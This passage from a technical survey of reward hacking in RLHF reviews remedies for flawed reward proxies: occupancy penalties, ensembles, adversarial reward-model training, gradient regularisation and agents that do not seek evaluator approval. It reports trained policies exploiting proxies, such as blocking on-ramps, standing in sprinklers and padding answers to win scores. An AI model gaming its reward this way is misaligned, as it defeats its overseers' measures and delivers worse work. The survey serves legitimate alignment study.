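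All these guarantees are for the worst case. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) objects that restricting the distribution discourages rare outputs even when the reward model is accurate on them. Its method instead lowers the scores of responses that look unfamiliar.

### Actions and the situations they lead to

An agent that acts over many steps can stay close to its reference in each action and still end up in very different situations. Suppose a reference agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of making an irreversible change, and a new policy raises this to 0.2%. The KL divergence between their actions is about 0.0004 nats per step. But after 1,000 steps, the chance that the change has happened is 63% for the reference and 86% for the new policy.

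In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising a policy when its occupancy measure differs from that of a base policy. The occupancy measure is the share of time a policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less. They call a proxy correlated if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions that the base policy visits. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times when people drive normally. But when the researchers trained self-driving cars in a simulator to maximise average speed, the cars blocked a motorway's on-ramp so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely.

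Their theorem uses the same inequality as the coverage bound. With both gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ)·( proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²) ),

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. If ρ is 0.9, χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.52. If ρ is only 0.3, the guaranteed gain at the same distance is never more than 0.15.

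They also prove that no penalty on the average difference in actions can give a similar guarantee in general. The proof relies on averaging over steps. The total KL divergence over an episode does limit how much the distribution of states can change, but it grows with the length of the episode, so limiting it may be very restrictive for a long task.

The table shows the true reward (higher is better) in four simulated tasks. The glucose task is to give insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. In the tomato task, a robot should water plants, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered.

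| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the glucose task, the policy could give slightly less insulin each time and stay close to the base policy's actions, but patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in occupancy from the base policy avoided this and achieved most of the possible improvement. A KL penalty on occupancy did almost as well, at −48.9, so the gain came mainly from comparing states instead of actions. In the pandemic task, even the best penalty achieved less than half of the possible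 improvement.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a real designer could not do. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, penalising actions and penalising occupancy are equivalent. The difference matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because their actions change the situations they face next.

Occupancy is also hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues estimated the ratio by training a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's, but this network is also a learned model and can be wrong in unfamiliar states. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the resulting policies still visited some states that the base policy never reached, where the penalty should have been enormous. The network was undertrained,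 and training it longer greatly reduced these visits. Estimating the ratio reliably for rare states remains an open problem.

Liu and colleagues also improved the guarantee by working out the worst true reward consistent with the correlation. In the example above with a correlation of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed gain from 0.52 to 0.62. Policies trained against that worst case did better in it than Laidlaw and colleagues' policies, and their true rewards were competitive. But the designer still has to guess the correlation, and no guarantee of this kind covers improvements that require reaching states the base policy never visits.

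### Learning from a fixed record

Pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded experience and can't try anything new. Such agents usually learn a value for each action, equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Picking the best next action selects for overestimates, and each overestimate feeds into the values of earlier actions. If the highest estimate is 0.5 too high at every step and each step counts for 99% of the one before, the total error approaches 50. An offline agent can't discover these mistakes by trying the actions it overvalues.

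Early deep-learning methods dealt with this by restricting the actions. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), introduced by Scott Fujimoto and co-authors in 2019, trains a generator to imitate the recorded actions, draws several candidates from it, adjusts them slightly and takes the one with the highest value. This is close to using best-of-n at every step, with a learned reference. BEAR, introduced by Aviral Kumar and co-authors the same year, keeps the agent within the support of the recorded behaviour but does not require it to copy how often each action occurs. The agent can therefore always take a good action that appears in only 1% of the record. This is risky because such a policy has coverage C = 100 in that state and relies on a value learned from few examples.

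During training, conservative Q-learning (CQL; Kumar et al., 2020) instead lowers the values of actions the agent would favour and raises those of recorded actions. Conservative objective models later applied the same idea to design problems.

Theorists also proved that sufficiently pessimistic methods need good coverage only of the policy they are compared with. Huang and colleagues explained in 2024 that the methods in these proofs were impractical for large language models or relied on unrealistic assumptions. The chi-squared penalty gives a similar guarantee more simply. Inference-time pessimism applies it to choosing whole answers, and the occupancy penalty applies it to agents that act over many steps with a flawed reward. Ordinary training recipes still usually use the KL penalty when the reward comes from a learned model.

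Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish optimising a flawed proxy from offline reinforcement learning, where the problem is an incomplete record and new experience would help. With a flawed proxy, more experience only makes the agent better at maximising the wrong reward, unless someone also supplies new information about the true objective.

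## Repairing the model instead of restricting the search

Keeping a policy near its reference leaves the reward model's errors in place and limits how much the policy can improve. Correcting the errors could let the policy safely move further. The most direct way to correct them is to collect new judgements on the outputs the optimiser produces.

### New judgements on the tuned policy's outputs

Reward models usually learn from comparisons between outputs of the policy before tuning. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) points out that few of these outputs deserve a high score, so the reward model can become unreliable at the high scores that tuning pushes the policy towards. The remedy, which Stiennon and colleagues used, is to sample from the tuned policy, ask people to compare the new outputs, retrain the reward model and tune again.

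Retraining corrects the errors that the last search found, but the next search exploits the largest that remain. Suppose a reward model has 1,000 separate faults, and the number of points each one adds to the score follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The largest fault then adds about 7.5 points on average. If each round repairs only the largest remaining fault, the first repair lowers the maximum by 1 point on average, the second by half a point and the third by a third of a point. After 100 repairs, the largest remaining fault still adds about 2.3 points on average. Real retraining can fix many similar faults at once, but it can also introduce new ones.

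*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) measured the results of four rounds of training. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model compared the answers. The team then trained a 70-million-parameter reward model on the comparisons and tuned the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at those distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version tested. In every round, the proxy's scores diverged from the gold scores again when the policy moved far enough from the newest data.

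Training each reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best, partly because the last model then had four times as much data as the first. But a model trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first-round model, which was also trained on 1,000, so the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number.

The starting point of each round of tuning also mattered. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable choice, although it discards the previous round's progress. Policies that continued from the previous round had already over-optimised, and even with better reward models their average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policies' outputs after long training. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that fresh comparisons should help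 a policy that continues from the previous round, but it assumes each stage is short enough to end before serious harm is done.

Repeated labelling is slow and expensive, and it helps only if the labellers notice the fault. If training has taught a model to write wrong answers that people find convincing, more labels from the same people will reinforce the problem.

### Using several reward models

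A cheaper approach is to train several reward models on the same data and trust a high score only when they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores r₁, …, r_k of such an ensemble:

- Mean: the average score, m.
- Lowest score: min(r₁, …, r_k).
- Variance penalty: m − λ·v, where v is the variance of the k scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

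Suppose five models give one answer scores of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 4.8, and all five give a second answer 1.5. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.8 against 1.5, because one model is wrong. Its lowest score is 0.9, and its penalised score with λ = 0.5 is 0.67, so both cautious rules choose the second answer.

The experiment followed Gao and colleagues' design, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model and ensembles of five much smaller models. The models in each ensemble differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. To imitate disagreement between human labellers, the team also ran a version with a quarter of the labels reversed.

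With best-of-n, neither cautious rule showed any overoptimisation up to n = 12,500. Their final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average for a single reward model when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Using the plain mean still led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, and that penalty noticeably lowered the final score.

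Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using human judgements. They suspected that the members of ensembles like Coste and colleagues' were too similar because they all start from the same pretrained language model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each.

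All 25 reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of the same 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on the test data therefore gave little indication of how the models would behave when used to select outputs.

More varied ensembles worked better. With the largest reward models, a separate judge preferred the selected summary to one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time when a single reward model was used, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. In reinforcement learning, the judge's score also declined less often with separate pretraining.

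But even the varied ensembles shared faults. In the human comparisons for a chatbot, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers used a list format. After training against the ensemble, about half of the chatbot's answers did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes mistakes easier to avoid.

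Adding members doesn't help with such faults. Suppose each member's error on an answer is b + eᵢ, where b is common to all members and the eᵢ are independent with a standard deviation of s. Averaging five members reduces the standard deviation of the independent part to 0.45·s but leaves b unchanged. Taking the lowest of five scores lowers the result by about 1.16·s on average, but if s is the same for every answer, this doesn't change how the answers compare. If all five models give lists an extra point, their disagreement doesn't increase, and neither does the penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves more generally that when scores are averaged, the policy approaches the one that is best for the members' shared average, including any bias in it, as the ensemble grows.

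This partly explains why the two studies differ. Coste and colleagues' gold model labelled the training data and also served as the ground truth, so any quirks in its preferences counted as correct. Eisenstein and colleagues compared what the policies wrote with what people had chosen.

Later results suggest that disagreement between reward models is most useful as a warning of extreme cases. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the disagreement between two reward models with a gold score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary answers, where penalising disagreement would mostly have added noise, and −0.70 on answers generated to provoke disagreement. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one, although ensembles of larger models did nearly as well as pooling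 all the data.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives a reward less weight when either the learned models or the people who rated the behaviour disagree among themselves. In small grid worlds with simulated annotators, this cut exploitation of the reward by up to 93.6%. The method assumes that an upper limit on the reward's average error rises with disagreement. That assumption fails in cases like the chatbot's lists, where the models agreed and were wrong.

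### Training on answers that fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, searches for errors in the reward model before the main policy can exploit them. It trains a separate language model to write bad answers that the reward model scores highly, then retrains the reward model on those answers.

The search needs a target reward model, r₁, and a second one, r₂. If an answer scores above the target's average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, the attacking model earns

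r₁ − λ·r₂,

where λ is about 10. Answers below that average earn much less. An answer that scores 2 with the target and −1 with the second model earns 12 points, while one that scores 2 with both earns −18. The attacker therefore learns to write answers that the target overrates and the second model considers terrible.

The team kept the answers with unusually high disagreement and paired each with an ordinary answer to the same prompt whose score was above average. It labelled the ordinary answer as better without asking anyone, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

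Before this retraining, the attack worked very well, even on leading public reward models. Human judges confirmed that a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model had scored the worse answer higher in every pair they checked. The rate was 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt. The smaller Nemotron model failed to penalise gibberish in the middle of long answers, and the larger one gave high scores to text without punctuation.

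Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained in the ordinary way. Their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that developers have more time to stop training before quality falls. Accuracy on a standard test of reward models rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, which is further evidence that such tests are a poor measure of resistance to optimisation. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training, and adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policies worse.

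Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss errors that all the reward models share. The scoring rule steers the attacker away from them, as the −18 points in the example show. They also found that attacks on one reward model rarely worked on the others. This might mean that most errors are peculiar to one model, or only that the search favoured errors of that kind. The attack's failure after two rounds shows resistance to that attack, but a different search might still succeed.

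### Avoiding sharp peaks

Ackermann and colleagues leave the reward model unchanged and try to guide the policy towards outputs that it scores accurately. They argue that many exploited errors are sharp peaks, where a small change in the output causes a large change in the score. For example, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of some odd brackets, and low marks without them. Their method, gradient regularisation, trains the policy to maximise

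J − γ·‖∇J‖²,

where J is the average proxy score and ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The squared length ‖∇J‖² is large where small changes to the parameters quickly change the score, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. At the very top of a peak the gradient is zero, however sharp the peak is, but the penalty makes the steep climb towards a sharp one unattractive.

The argument that this avoids errors has three steps:

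1. Penalising the gradient favours flat maxima, where small changes to the policy's parameters barely lower the score.
2. At a flat maximum, two similar outputs from the policy rarely have very different proxy scores.
3. If the true reward changes only gradually between similar outputs, a large gap between their proxy scores must be an error. Fewer such gaps therefore mean fewer errors of this kind.

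The third step has an exact form. Take pairs of outputs that are at most a distance δ apart, and suppose the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Let P be the probability that two outputs from the policy are this close and yet have proxy scores that differ by more than K, where K is larger than Lδ. The reward model's average loss on comparisons then exceeds the best possible loss by at least

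2·(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))²·P,

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. If K = 2, Lδ = 0.2 and P is 10%, the excess is at least 0.022. Flatter maxima have a lower P, which removes this source of loss. But the formula gives only a minimum, so a policy with no sharp pairs at all could still have a very inaccurate reward model.

In the summarisation runs, the gradient norm, the sharpness of the maximum and the reward model's loss fell together. The gradient norm grew when a policy began to exploit a language model judge.

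The next table compares the method against a KL penalty on small Qwen models. The first three rows show how often GPT-4.1 nano chose the trained model's answers over reference answers, and the remaining rows show accuracy on GSM8K school mathematics problems.

| Task and source of reward | Model size | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5 billion | 16.9% | 18.5% |
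| Instructions, reward model | 1.5 billion | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3 billion | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 0.5 billion | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics, rule-based checker | 1.5 billion | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 0.5 billion | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, language model judge | 1.5 billion | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did better in every comparison. The instruction-following results are the fairest comparison, because the team tuned the strength of each penalty there. In two of those three cases, the gradient penalty's advantage was under two percentage points. The penalty adds little computation. In one set-up, generating a batch of answers took 7.4 seconds, and the penalty lengthened the subsequent update from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

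The gradient penalty also helped on a harder set of mathematics problems with a rule-based checker. Without a penalty, accuracy on the hardest group of questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2%, then fell to 14.3% as training concentrated on easier questions. With the gradient penalty, accuracy reached 16.2%.

The theory does not strictly cover language models, because it assumes that outputs vary continuously. It also requires a measure of distance under which the true reward changes gradually. In mathematics, changing one digit can make a right answer wrong, so the score should sometimes change sharply.

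A more basic gap is that a region can be both flat and wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty might then encourage exploitation, and that a small gradient would be falsely reassuring. They did not see this in their experiments and know of no reward with such a region. However, the shared faults that Eisenstein and colleagues found seem plausible examples. If a reward model steadily adds points for length, similar summaries get similar scores, and there is no sharp peak by which to detect the error. The image classifiers that confidently assigned noise to classes such as "cat" were also wrong across vast regions.

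### Agents that don't look for the highest score

Alex Turner, who devised the raffle example, thinks designers should stop trying to build an evaluator that nothing can fool. He objects to designs in which the agent's goal is to find plans that its evaluator scores highly, because such an agent has a reason to look for the evaluator's mistakes.

He compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares only about how the mother would rate each plan, and the other cares about working hard. At first they behave alike. But suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives higher ratings to plans that involve time near the gym. The first child will eventually discover this and spend less time studying. The second child has no reason to look for such quirks, even if the mother's judgement is just as poor.

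Turner accepts the use of scores during training. A reward changes how an agent thinks, but it doesn't necessarily make the agent want rewards. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* therefore argues that training could produce an agent with good goals even if the training objective has errors that a thorough search could exploit.

But someone has to train the second child, and training against a score is itself a search for whatever scores highly. One critic asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a child who values difficult work for its own sake, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, trainers who want an AI to make diamonds might mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones and reward those too. The resulting agent might sincerely want pictures of diamonds, and it would pursue them as effectively as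 it would real diamonds.

Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect. An agent that cares about diamonds wants to avoid being fooled by a fake, whereas one that cares about its evaluator's score benefits from a fake that the evaluator accepts. The critic doubted that this removes the problem. An agent looking for more efficient ways to make diamonds would still have to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and its search would tend to exploit any weakness in its own concept of a diamond.

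The experiments on reward models support the critic's point about training. Training filled the summaries of Stiennon and colleagues' model with pleas for help, although there is no sign that the model understood or wanted its reward. Training can reinforce only what a policy happens to produce, though, so it will miss many errors that an agent could find by deliberately studying its evaluator. Turner's proposal would remove this deliberate search, but training would still need the other defences.

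*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that an AI is more likely to exploit a helper model that oversees it if the helper supplies its training signal than if the helper's output has little to do with what training rewards. A developer could therefore keep one reward model out of the training signal and use it only to decide when to stop training. This protection would weaken if the developer ran many training runs and kept the one that this model scored highest, because that would be best-of-n selection against the model.
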